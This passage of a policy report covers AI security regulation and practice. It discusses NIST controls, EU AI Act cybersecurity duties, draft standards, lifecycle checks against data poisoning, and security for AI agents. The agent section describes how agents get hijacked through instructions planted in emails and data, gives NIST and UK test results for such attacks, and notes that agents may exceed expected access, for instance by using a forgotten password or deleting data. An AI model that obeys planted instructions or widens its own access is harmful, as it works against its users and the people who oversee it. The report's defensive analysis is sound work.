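The main doubt is whether controls written for programmed behaviour can handle behaviour a model has learned. NIST shares some of this doubt. A report on its AI incidents workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warns that conventional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

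Some controls still apply to AI, but organisations have to carry them out differently. Under CM-04, an organisation analyses the impact of a change before making it. With ordinary software, an engineer can often do this by reading the code. Megas and colleagues note that it may be impossible to predict how a change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. The bank can still comply by retraining a copy of the loan model in a separate environment and attacking that copy before release.

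Other controls fit AI less well. For SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, the outline suggests scanning inputs for system commands, much as programmers look for SQL injection. This scan would miss an applicant who invents an income, because the input is a plausible number in the right field and contains no command. The outline's text on automated monitoring also assumes that tools can identify evasion and poisoning, but it doesn't name any such tool or set an acceptable rate of missed attacks. The bank could therefore install monitoring software and pass its audit but still approve the dishonest applicant.

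## Cybersecurity requirements under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some AI security a legal duty, whereas NIST's overlays are voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires them. The Act, published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, binds companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. Its main security requirements are in Article 15, for high-risk AI systems, and Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models.

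Under the Act, an authority can demand a bank's evidence, disagree with its judgement and order it to withdraw a system. Fines for breaching Article 15 or Article 55 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms fined under Article 15, the maximum is the lower of the two. In December 2026, only Article 55 applied.

### Article 15: high-risk systems

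A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, education and credit assessment. The bank's loan model is therefore high-risk. A bank that builds the model itself has the duties of a "provider", but if it buys the model, most of those duties fall on the seller.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system learns from its own outputs. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

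For AI-specific weaknesses, paragraph 5 calls for measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, quote the shorter list in the draft law. It left out model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and required measures only to "prevent and control for" attacks. The final text has five verbs. If someone poisoned the bank's loan records, they might mean:

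| Verb | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Check who at the supplier can alter the records |
| Detect | Look for groups of records that push the model towards approval |
| Respond | Stop using the model and assess applications by hand |
| Resolve | Remove the false records and retrain |
| Control | Cap the size of loan that the model can approve alone |

Article 15 does not list prompt injection, although a regulator could treat a malicious email as an input designed to cause a mistake. The article probably would not apply to the bank's email assistant anyway, because summarising email is not a high-risk use. Bezombes and colleagues point out that the Act classifies systems by their intended use and its consequences for health, safety and rights, whereas a security specialist would also ask how likely an attack is. A system that is easy to attack can therefore fall outside Article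 15.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses this risk. Providers must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

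The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" could mean. Its chapter on safety and security is voluntary and was written for this group of providers. A signatory first defines a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, including at least outside groups not working for a state and insiders. That is close to RAND's SL3. The signatory then chooses safeguards to meet the goal, such as:

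- keeping a register of every place where the weights are stored
- encrypting the weights
- restricting the software and people that can reach them
- screening staff who have access
- testing the defences with simulated break-ins.

A signatory can replace a listed safeguard if the alternative achieves the same objective. The commitment ends once the weights are public, because they no longer need protection from theft. It also doesn't cover a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

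Article 15 mainly covers attempts to fool or corrupt a system, while the Code's security commitment mainly covers theft and unauthorised access. A developer that protects its model weights very well could still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in an email.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies.

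### What a harmonised standard gives a firm

The terms "appropriate" and "adequate" are hard to test against, and European law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard for particular requirements. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply, but only with those requirements. An authority can still challenge the firm, but it has to explain why following the standard wasn't enough.

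An inspector might ask the bank why it tried only evasion attacks that need fewer than 1,000 queries. If there is a harmonised standard, the bank can show that it followed the standard in choosing its tests. Otherwise, it has to justify the query limit, the choice of attacks and the result it considered acceptable, and another inspector might disagree. The bank can still comply without a standard, but it will probably spend more on lawyers and may have to redo the work when one is published.

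Providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The bank may assess its own loan model whether or not it has applied such standards or specifications.

The standards for high-risk AI systems are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were in development. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, already listed that standard as published, so the two sources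 may be dating different steps.

The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It describes the Code of Practice as a comparable tool for compliance, but European Parliament Research notes that the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

### ENISA's study of the gaps

In March 2023, Bezombes and colleagues examined whether existing standards could support the future AI Act. They concentrated on ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose standards the EU could harmonise. Another survey had counted more than 250 AI standards documents, but the researchers found it almost impossible to read those still in preparation and could judge them only by their titles.

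They mainly argued that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI if someone explains how to apply them. They considered ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002 relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the quality standard ISO 9001 especially relevant to integrity. Data poisoning was one of their examples. Quality standards already contain measures against "data manipulation" but don't use the word "poisoning", so guidance could explain that those measures apply to it.

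This is convincing for an employee who edits the bank's loan records without permission. It is less convincing for evasion, where nobody has manipulated any stored data and the software works as written. Bezombes and colleagues recognised several limits themselves:

- A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 9001 concerns an organisation, while the right safeguards depend on the particular system.
- Standards lacked metrics and test procedures suited to machine learning.
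- Defences against evasion and poisoning were still research topics, and published results were often not comparable.
- Systems that keep learning in operation would need continuous checks of their data, and perhaps continuous certification, which nobody yet knew how to carry out.
- No standard adequately covered the skills of the people who test, audit and certify AI systems.

The study is inconsistent about tracing where data and models came from. Its summary suggests that existing standards don't address the subject, but its conclusion says that standards and drafts cover it well and that it is neglected in practice. The conclusion fits the bank better, since the bank can find a provenance control in ISO/IEC 42001 and still not implement it.

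Standards bodies have since filled some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks on AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed a series on testing AI as unfinished.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Cybersecurity is one of five "foundational" subjects for the Act's standards, according to a 2025 presentation in a Council of the EU document. The committee responsible, JTC 21, has drafted prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5). The "pr" prefix marks it as a proposal, and according to the cover of the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it should not be referred to as a European Standard.

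The draft sets out a sequence of steps for a provider. The bank would describe its loan model's purpose, assets and surroundings, identify AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and decide which risks matter. It would then choose measures against the five kinds of problem in Article 15(5), test them and document the results. The draft arranges the measures by the five verbs in the law (prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for), so a section on detecting data poisoning, for example, follows one on preventing it.

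Some definitions are broader than the law's wording suggests. Data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system looks up while running, and confidentiality attacks include extracting an operator's hidden instructions. "Model evasion" covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on a specific input, including an applicant inventing a large income. That invented income might not count as an "adversarial example", which has to differ only slightly from a normal input.

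The testing clause is more specific than anything in EN 304 223. It has separate parts on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, red-teaming and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Under that last part, the bank would consider the former employee who still has a copy of the model.

The draft is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough. The part on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is very unlikely to set a threshold for every combination of system and attack. The general section on generative AI is only about a page long and doesn't follow the five-verb structure. That is little space if the standard is to cover prompt injection in high-risk systems, although the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

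One principle in the draft lets a provider use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Another is that no measures can remove all risk. Both concessions are sensible because researchers keep breaking the defences, but a provider could exploit the first to avoid an expensive test.

The draft standard prEN 18282 doesn't cover ordinary cybersecurity. An attacker who took over a bank's loan model with a stolen password could alter its outputs, which Article 15 is meant to prevent. The bank would need ordinary security standards to guard against this, and the presumption of conformity from prEN 18282 wouldn't cover them.

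National standards bodies began commenting and voting on the draft standard *prEN 18282* on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than planned (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). This stage is called the enquiry. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue marks the draft "Not Harmonized" and gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. German readers could comment until 15 July (DIN, 2026). The standard was still in development in October.

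To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that delayed AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry go into the next version, so firms might have to follow a first edition with errors that reviewers had already reported. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, publication of the remaining standards also depends on a positive assessment by the Commission.

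### Why EN 304 223 doesn't give the presumption

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a finished European Standard, but following it does not give a firm a presumption of conformity with the AI Act in the meantime, because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal for the Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's standards.

ETSI has mapped the requirements of EN 304 223 to the Act and describes the standard as "positioned to support" the cybersecurity provisions, but it names JTC 21 as the committee whose standards will underpin the Act. The bank can include its work under EN 304 223 in its evidence, but it still has to explain how that work satisfies Article 15.

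### The calendar

The EU amended the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have applied.

| Date | Security duties |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk |
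| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce Article 55, including with fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to listed uses, such as credit assessment and hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In August 2026 the Commission reportedly sent its first binding information requests to providers of general-purpose models, asking about their security practices. Providers must answer, but a request doesn't mean that they have broken the law.

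### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Among other things, manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list each product's software components and supply security updates. Importers and distributors have fewer obligations.

A firm that sells a loan model as installable software would come under both laws. If a bank builds the same model for its own use, normally only the AI Act would apply, because the bank is not selling a product.

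To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI product as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's product rules and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. The seller still has to establish what that protection is, which prEN 18282 is supposed to specify. The product must also meet Article 15's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

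The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on known vulnerabilities is awkward to apply to learned behaviour, because the seller may know of inputs that fool the model and have no patch for them. The rule depends on the seller's risk assessment, so a regulator would probably accept other safeguards, but the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act leave this open to dispute. In Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026), the legal consultant Andres Ojaver says the need to align the AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act and other laws is an additional difficulty.

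Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also recent. In August 2026, ETSI proposed 17 final draft standards for products such as network devices and internet-connected appliances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. The first standard supporting the act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

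### Was the delay justified?

The EU postponed the high-risk duties largely because the standards weren't ready. Supporters of the delay can argue that it is unfair to fine a firm for failing to meet a requirement that nobody has defined. A large bank can pay specialists to interpret "appropriate", but a start-up may have to guess or leave the market. Even if prEN 18282 is published on 12 January 2027, firms with listed uses will have less than 11 months to apply it.

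The objection to the delay is that companies keep putting high-risk systems into use in the meantime, and those systems may stay outside the rules afterwards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. A bank that introduces its loan model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore never have to meet Article 15. This gives the bank a reason to rush the model into service and avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it safer.

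Such a bank would still have to secure personal data under EU data protection law and manage the risks to its computer systems under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Neither law mentions evasion or data poisoning, so the bank could follow both without testing whether a dishonest applicant can fool its model.

The case for waiting is stronger for detailed rules on how to test and how much resistance to attack is enough than for basic precautions. The bank doesn't need prEN 18282 to limit queries, record its data sources or test its model on a few hundred invented incomes. The EU could have required those steps on the original date and postponed the rest, but the Omnibus postponed all of Article 15.

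## Adding security to each phase of an AI project

The EU AI Act, EN 304 223 and NIST's overlays set out what an organisation should achieve, but mostly leave open who does the work and when. CRISP-DM gives data scientists a schedule, but it includes no security tasks. Several writers have proposed ways to fit security requirements into the phases of a project. Their proposals are voluntary, and none of the publications reports testing whether teams that used the proposal built systems that were harder to attack.

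### A checklist based on assets

Kempka and Schaad wrote *Securing the ML Lifecycle* (2022) for software architects, product managers and operations staff. The article appeared in the Industry IoT Consortium's journal but presents their own views, not the consortium's.

The analysis starts from four assets: the training data, the training configuration (such as the algorithm, settings and selected features), the trained model, and the queries with their answers. For each asset, the team considers stealing, poisoning, inference and evasion (SPIE). CRISP-DM has no step for protecting the configuration, even though an attacker who knows which features a model uses can tell which details are worth falsifying.

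The assets may have different owners. In one of the article's examples, a hospital sends medical images to a cloud platform, where a supplier regularly retrains a commercial model on them. The hospital, the supplier and the cloud operator could each assume that another is checking the images for tampering.

The article ends with a checklist of 17 questions. Twelve are "standard" questions that any software team should ask, and five are "advanced" questions that require detailed knowledge of machine learning. One standard question is what an attacker would gain by evading the model, so even a non-specialist has to think about attackers. But the questions about poisoned training data and testing the model against attacks are advanced, so a team that stopped after the standard questions would miss two of the checks that CRISP-DM most obviously lacks. The checklist also omits monitoring, retraining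 and retirement, all of which the hospital's model needs.

### Three levels of maturity

Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2023), in *MLSMM*, proposed a Machine Learning Security Maturity Model, with which an organisation can rate its own practices and plan improvements. They took the idea of maturity levels from an OWASP model for ordinary software and most of the content from the mitigations in MITRE ATLAS. The draft has 19 practices, spread over nine phases from model requirements to monitoring, and each practice has three levels:

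| Practice | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening models against attack | Teams do it when they can, without a fixed method | The organisation does it the same way for every model | It is a planned part of all training |
| Combining several models (an ensemble) | Teams use simple ensembles, such as voting | Teams add or remove ensembles in response to specific threats | Teams keep shuffling the ensemble so that it leaks less information |

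A manager with 20 models can use the levels to see which teams need help. Jedrzejewski and colleagues don't expect the top level everywhere, and each organisation chooses its own targets.

The levels mostly measure how regularly a team does something, not how well it works. A bank could harden every model by design and reach level 3, yet still have a model that most attacks succeed against. Level 1 for ensembles is also very easy to reach, because many data scientists combine models to improve accuracy and would qualify without having thought about security.

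The researchers called the work a "Blue Sky idea paper". They still had to write the full questionnaire and planned to test it with industry partners.

### MLSecOps

In DevOps, programmers and operations staff share one largely automated process for building, testing and releasing software. DevSecOps adds security checks to that process. MLOps applies the same automation to machine learning, and MLSecOps is MLOps with security checks.

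The most detailed guide is *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 white paper from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It builds on a paper by the telecoms company Ericsson, and researchers at Dell helped extend that work. It divides an AI project into nine stages: planning, data engineering, experimentation, pipeline development, continuous integration, continuous deployment, continuous training, model serving and monitoring. For each stage, it lists likely attacks, safeguards, free tools and the staff who should be involved.

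OpenSSF's most useful addition to CRISP-DM is the stage for continuous training, in which new data triggers retraining and release with little human involvement. OpenSSF warns that frequent updates leave too little time for manual security reviews, so the checks have to be automatic too. It also describes hypothetical attacks on these checks. For example, an attacker could poison the test data so that a bad model passes, or send many strange but harmless inputs until staff stop reacting to alerts.

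The recommended tools include Sigstore, which signs model files so that recipients can detect a swapped one, and GUAC, which can trace which models were trained on a data source that later turns out to be malicious. OpenSSF runs both projects, but it acknowledges that a signature is useless unless someone verifies it and that an ordinary code scanner won't detect that a team's evaluation script is too weak. The last of the guide's nine stages is monitoring. The guide mentions disposal only briefly and has no stage for retirement.

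### Security in model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that tells users what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it may fail. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Neither standard format has a section on security. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes one for model cards, with five parts:

- a risk analysis, including who has access and what an attacker could gain
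- the sources of the training and test data, and any cleaning against poisoning
- protections built into the model, such as a watermark
- measures against theft and inference attacks, such as a limit on queries
- security tests and their results.

Datasheets would include four extra questions: whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, what its creators did to counter attacks, whether they keep a list of known attacks on it, and whether they will issue security updates. A bank that downloads a public dataset could learn from the list of known attacks that someone had poisoned an earlier version.

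Appel acknowledges that a public card could also help attackers. If a company publishes a limit of 1,000 queries an hour, someone copying the model can send 990 to stay under it. The company could keep the details in an internal version and publish only that a limit exists. Staff filling in the card may also leave blanks or write something false when they don't know the answers.

Appel outlines a trial but does not report running it. An organisation would require some of its staff to use the new documentation. Testers would then attack systems documented with and without it and compare how often the attacks succeeded. This is a good design if the organisation assigns teams at random. If it relied on volunteers, they might be people who already cared about security, and their systems would probably have done better even without the new documentation.

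### A job-application model, phase by phase

In one NIST example, a model scans job applicants' résumés, predicts how successful each candidate will be and does the initial screening. The employer then updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. This model is harder to secure than the loan model because interview results arrive every month, and the people who report them may care who gets the job.

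Suppose an employer builds such a model and lets an outside recruitment agency hold some of the first interviews. The table follows the project through CRISP-DM's six phases and adds operation and retirement. The requirements come from EN 304 223 and the control numbers from NIST's January 2026 outline. The combination is an illustration and does not appear in either document.

| Phase | CRISP-DM task | Possible attack | Requirement or control | Record |
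|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | List requirements and risks | The agency plans to favour its own candidates | EN 304 223, principle 3: analyse threats | Dated threat model that names the agency, applicants and staff as possible attackers |
| Data understanding | Collect data, verify its quality | The agency reports false interview results | Principle 5: check data; SR-04, provenance | Who reported each result, when, and who confirmed it |
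| Data preparation | Select and integrate data | An employee changes the mix of data sources | CM-03, change control; SI-07, integrity | Approved changes, hash of the final dataset |
| Modelling | Choose a technique, build the model | A downloaded model contains a backdoor | Principle 7: justify using a poorly documented model; SR-11, authenticity | Written justification, source and hash of the download |
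| Evaluation | Compare results with objectives | An applicant hides keywords in white text | Principle 9: test before release; SA-15(01), quality metrics | Target set in advance, attacks tried, success rates |
| Deployment | Plan deployment | Someone swaps the approved model file | Principle 8: publish hashes; AC-06, least privilege | Result of the hash check, list of accounts that can release a model |
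| Operation | Only a plan for monitoring | A coaching firm sends hundreds of fake résumés to copy the model | Principle 12: log actions; SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Logs, alerts, and what staff did about them |
| Retirement | None | A thief finds applicants' data in a forgotten copy | Principle 13: delete data securely | List of copies and deletion dates, confirmation that the query interface is closed |

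In OpenSSF's scenario of an attack on data preparation, a dataset draws equally on two sources until an insider edits a settings file so that 70 percent comes from the less reliable one. The attack is easy to overlook because every record is genuine and would pass an individual check. A hash of the records wouldn't reveal the change if the insider made it before anyone calculated the hash, so the employer also has to control changes to the settings file. CACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, a blog post that adds security advice to a loose version of CRISP-DM, similarly warns about small changes to the programs that extract and reshape data for retraining.

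The hash in the deployment row may not protect the model if it is stored next to the model file, because someone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. OpenSSF therefore recommends encrypting hashes or sending them by another route.

An evaluation record is much better evidence than a threat model, which shows only that someone wrote it. The evaluation record contains a result that could have been bad, and an outsider could repeat the test.

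EN 304 223 is the only source for the retirement row. NIST's outline divides the life cycle into training, deployment and maintenance, and proposes no controls specifically for disposal. An employer that fully followed only NIST's overlay could still have ten years of résumés on an old server.

The rows also don't happen only once. With a monthly update, the team repeats everything from data understanding to deployment 12 times a year.

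### What the checks catch in a monthly update

All the figures in this example are invented. Each month the employer updates its model from 2,000 interview results. The agency reports 100 of them, and normally 20 of those 100 applicants succeed. This month it also marks 40 failed applicants as successful, and all 40 résumés mention the same obscure certificate. The agency's share of false data is

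40 ÷ 2,000 = 2 percent

Even something this small can matter if no other résumé mentions the certificate, because the agency then controls all the evidence about it. The model may learn that the certificate predicts success, and the agency can then tell its future candidates to list it.

With provenance checks, the employer accepts a result only if it carries the signature of a known account and matches an application on file. The team would reject the 40 results if an outsider had uploaded them or an employee had altered them after the agency sent them. But the agency signed them itself, so all 40 pass. If someone discovers the fraud later, the team can at least remove every result from the agency and retrain the model.

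The team could also count successes by source. The agency's count has risen from 20 to 60, which someone should notice. If the agency had instead falsified four results a month for ten months, each month's count would have been about 24, which is well within normal variation.

The team holds out 1,000 older applications whose results its own recruiters have confirmed, and never trains on them. Before each release, it compares the current model with the updated one on this set. The current model gets 800 right.

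If none of the 1,000 applications mentions the certificate, the planted link has no effect on the test. The updated model could easily get 800 right as well, and the team would release it.

The 40 false results might instead have no certificate in common and only make the model slightly worse. Suppose the updated model gets 35 cases wrong that the current one got right, and 25 right that the current one got wrong, so its score falls to 790. Two equally good models that disagreed on 60 cases would differ by at least ten about one time in four by chance. The team would therefore have little reason to stop the release, though a fall to 700 would be a clear warning.

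The comparison works only because the agency can't change the test set. If the team instead set aside a random part of this month's results, as in CRISP-DM's usual test, the test set would include some of the false ones. But an old test set gradually becomes less like current applications, so the team has to update it with results that somebody has verified.

The team can list this month's applicants on whom the current and updated models disagree, which takes less work and could be more effective. If the current model would have put forward 12 of the 40 certificate holders and the updated one puts forward all 40, a recruiter reading the list would probably ask why.

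Without any knowledge of machine learning, the employer could also recheck ten randomly chosen agency interviews each month, for instance by speaking to the applicants again. If a recheck always exposes a false result, the chance of finding at least one of the 40 false results is above 99 percent. For the slower attack, with four false results in 100, the chance is 35 percent in any one month but nearly 99 percent over ten months.

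None of these checks would reveal applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. Those applicants never get an interview, so there is no result to train or test on. If an attacker taught the model to reject candidates from a rival agency, the monthly updates would contain few cases that could correct it. The employer would have to interview some rejected applicants to detect these errors.

### The cost for a small team

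The five phases that recur each month produce at least 60 records a year. If each record took half an hour by hand, again an invented figure, they would take 30 hours in total. Software can produce many of them, such as hashes, signature checks and logs. Attacking the model before release is more expensive because it requires someone who knows how.

OpenSSF involves a security engineer in all nine of its stages, but a start-up with five employees probably doesn't have one. OpenSSF advises recruiting specialists or training existing staff but doesn't estimate the cost. It also admits that the new checks can slow development at first. It argues that fixing problems later costs more, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for this either. Its suggestion to start with a few important tools that are easy to integrate is more practical.

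The UK government wrote its implementation guide for small firms and charities as well as large organisations, and says they may meet the Code's provisions in ways the guide doesn't describe. A small employer could therefore argue that rechecking ten interviews a month is part of its data check.

Many small employers will buy a screening tool instead of building one, so the seller will do most of the tasks in the modelling and deployment rows. But if the tool learns from the employer's own interview results, the employer still has to check those results, because the seller can't tell when an agency is lying.

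### Does it become paperwork?

Adding a security step to every phase can easily turn into paperwork. If a compliance officer filled in a form for each of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223 at every monthly update, that would add up to 864 forms a year. Nobody requires this, but it is simpler than deciding which provisions matter for a given update.

Experience with model cards supports the objection. Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a card, even though the hosting site encouraged developers to write one. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but fewer than 20 percent of the cards had anything under risks and limitations. Developers would probably often leave a security section blank too, unless something depended on filling it in.

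One remedy is to make the release depend on the check itself. OpenSSF describes doing this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator can't tamper with. The test runs inside it and produces a signed statement that links the model, the test data and the score. The production system then accepts only models above a set score. Staff can't exaggerate the result or look at the test cases, and nobody has to fill in a form. However, if the test set didn't mention the certificate, the statement would accurately report the poisoned model's 800 correct answers.

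Another way to reduce the paperwork is to follow only some of the guidance. NIST tells organisations that they can borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them. However, a team under pressure may keep the easy suggestions and drop the attack tests.

For the job-application model, it would make sense to spend the monthly effort checking the agency's results by counting successes from each source, rechecking ten interviews and reading the list of changed decisions. The team should review the threat model when the system changes, such as when there is a new agency or a new source of résumés. If a check has never stopped a release or prompted a question, the team should test it with a few planted false records before deciding whether to keep it.

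## Guidance for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. The bank's email assistant becomes an agent once it can answer messages, move appointments or pay invoices without asking its owner to confirm each step. Most guidance specific to agents dates from December 2025 or later. All the documents below are voluntary.

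### What earlier guidance took for granted

Earlier guidance mostly assumes that a system has a fixed function. The loan model turns an application into a score, so the bank can list its inputs and outputs, remove functions it doesn't need and test the rest. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself, so it may take steps the bank didn't think to test. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes how an agent with broad access may use tools or data that nobody expected it to use, and delete a whole dataset by mistake. Even an agent with narrow access may find a forgotten password and use it to gain further access.

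Older guidance also relies on people to review outputs. A loan officer can look at a doubtful score before the bank pays out money, whereas an agent may have taken dozens of actions before anyone sees a result. Developers can make agents ask for approval first, but NIST warns that this can cause consent fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and 99 of the requests are harmless, its user will probably stop reading them. Criminals already exploit this fatigue by sending someone login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the user approves the plan before the agent has read an email that might mislead it.

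Older guidance assumes that a system clearly separates data from instructions, but a language model doesn't. An agent reads web pages, files and replies from other programs, any of which an outsider may have written. Some agents also save notes for later sessions, so an instruction planted today could take effect next week.

Prompt injection does more harm once a model can act. If a malicious email manipulates a chatbot that has no tools, the result is a bad summary, which causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. An agent that can send mail, delete files and pay invoices can do all three within seconds of reading the email.

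### How often hijacking worked

In January 2025, NIST's testing centre measured this kind of attack, which it calls agent hijacking, and reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a workplace chat and a bank. In each scenario, a user gave the agent a legitimate task, and the data it needed contained an instruction to do something harmful. The testers counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to these attacks.

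The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11 percent of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent runs in. A company that had tested only against the known attacks would have unknowingly understated the risk.

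The testers also took five harmful tasks and attempted each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for one attempt to 80 percent. If every attack had the same 57 percent chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.43^25

which is almost exactly 100 percent. The average stopped at 80 percent, so the agent must have resisted some of the attacks nearly every time.

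NIST found large differences between the tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could let an attacker take over the user's computer. It seldom completed a longer task that involved sending the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An average gives both the same weight as sending a stranger a harmless email, so a bank should look at the result for each task and at how much damage that task would do.

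These rates describe one old model and can't be applied to the agents of late 2026. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* provides newer evidence from a public competition. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. With about 19,000 attempts per model on average, a single success rules out immunity but is compatible with strong resistance. Resistance varied sharply between models, and the more capable ones weren't consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but not the other way round.

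### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a companion to its list for language models:

1. Agent goal hijack, where an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse, where the agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse, where the agent exploits borrowed or excessive access rights.
4. Supply chain weaknesses, such as a tampered plug-in.
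5. Unexpected code execution, where an attacker gets the agent to run a program.
6. Memory and context poisoning, where false information in stored notes affects later decisions.
7. Insecure communication between agents.
8. Cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads to others.
9. Exploitation of human trust, where a person approves something harmful because the agent's explanation is convincing.
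10. Rogue agents, which depart from their intended role.

The list for language models covered much of this with one entry, excessive agency. Separate entries are more useful because the risks have different remedies. The bank can deal with excessive access by removing permissions, but an assistant that is allowed to send email can still misuse that tool by sending a customer list to the wrong person. The ninth entry is a problem for any safeguard that depends on human approval. Like OWASP's other list, this one is based on its contributors' judgement rather than measured frequencies.

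### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how organisations were securing agents. Its request (Federal Register, 2026) mentions familiar practices such as least privilege and newer ones such as an instruction hierarchy, which ranks some sources of instructions above others.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. It is a programme of work and sets no requirements for companies. According to ExecutiveGov, its three priorities are to promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. By early December, NIST had drafted an index of attacks on agents as part of its new taxonomy but had not published its control overlay for agents, while the work on identity was further along.

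### Ten tenets for agent identity

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, came out on 5 February and drew more than 600 responses. Industry was working on the same problem, and the Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026.

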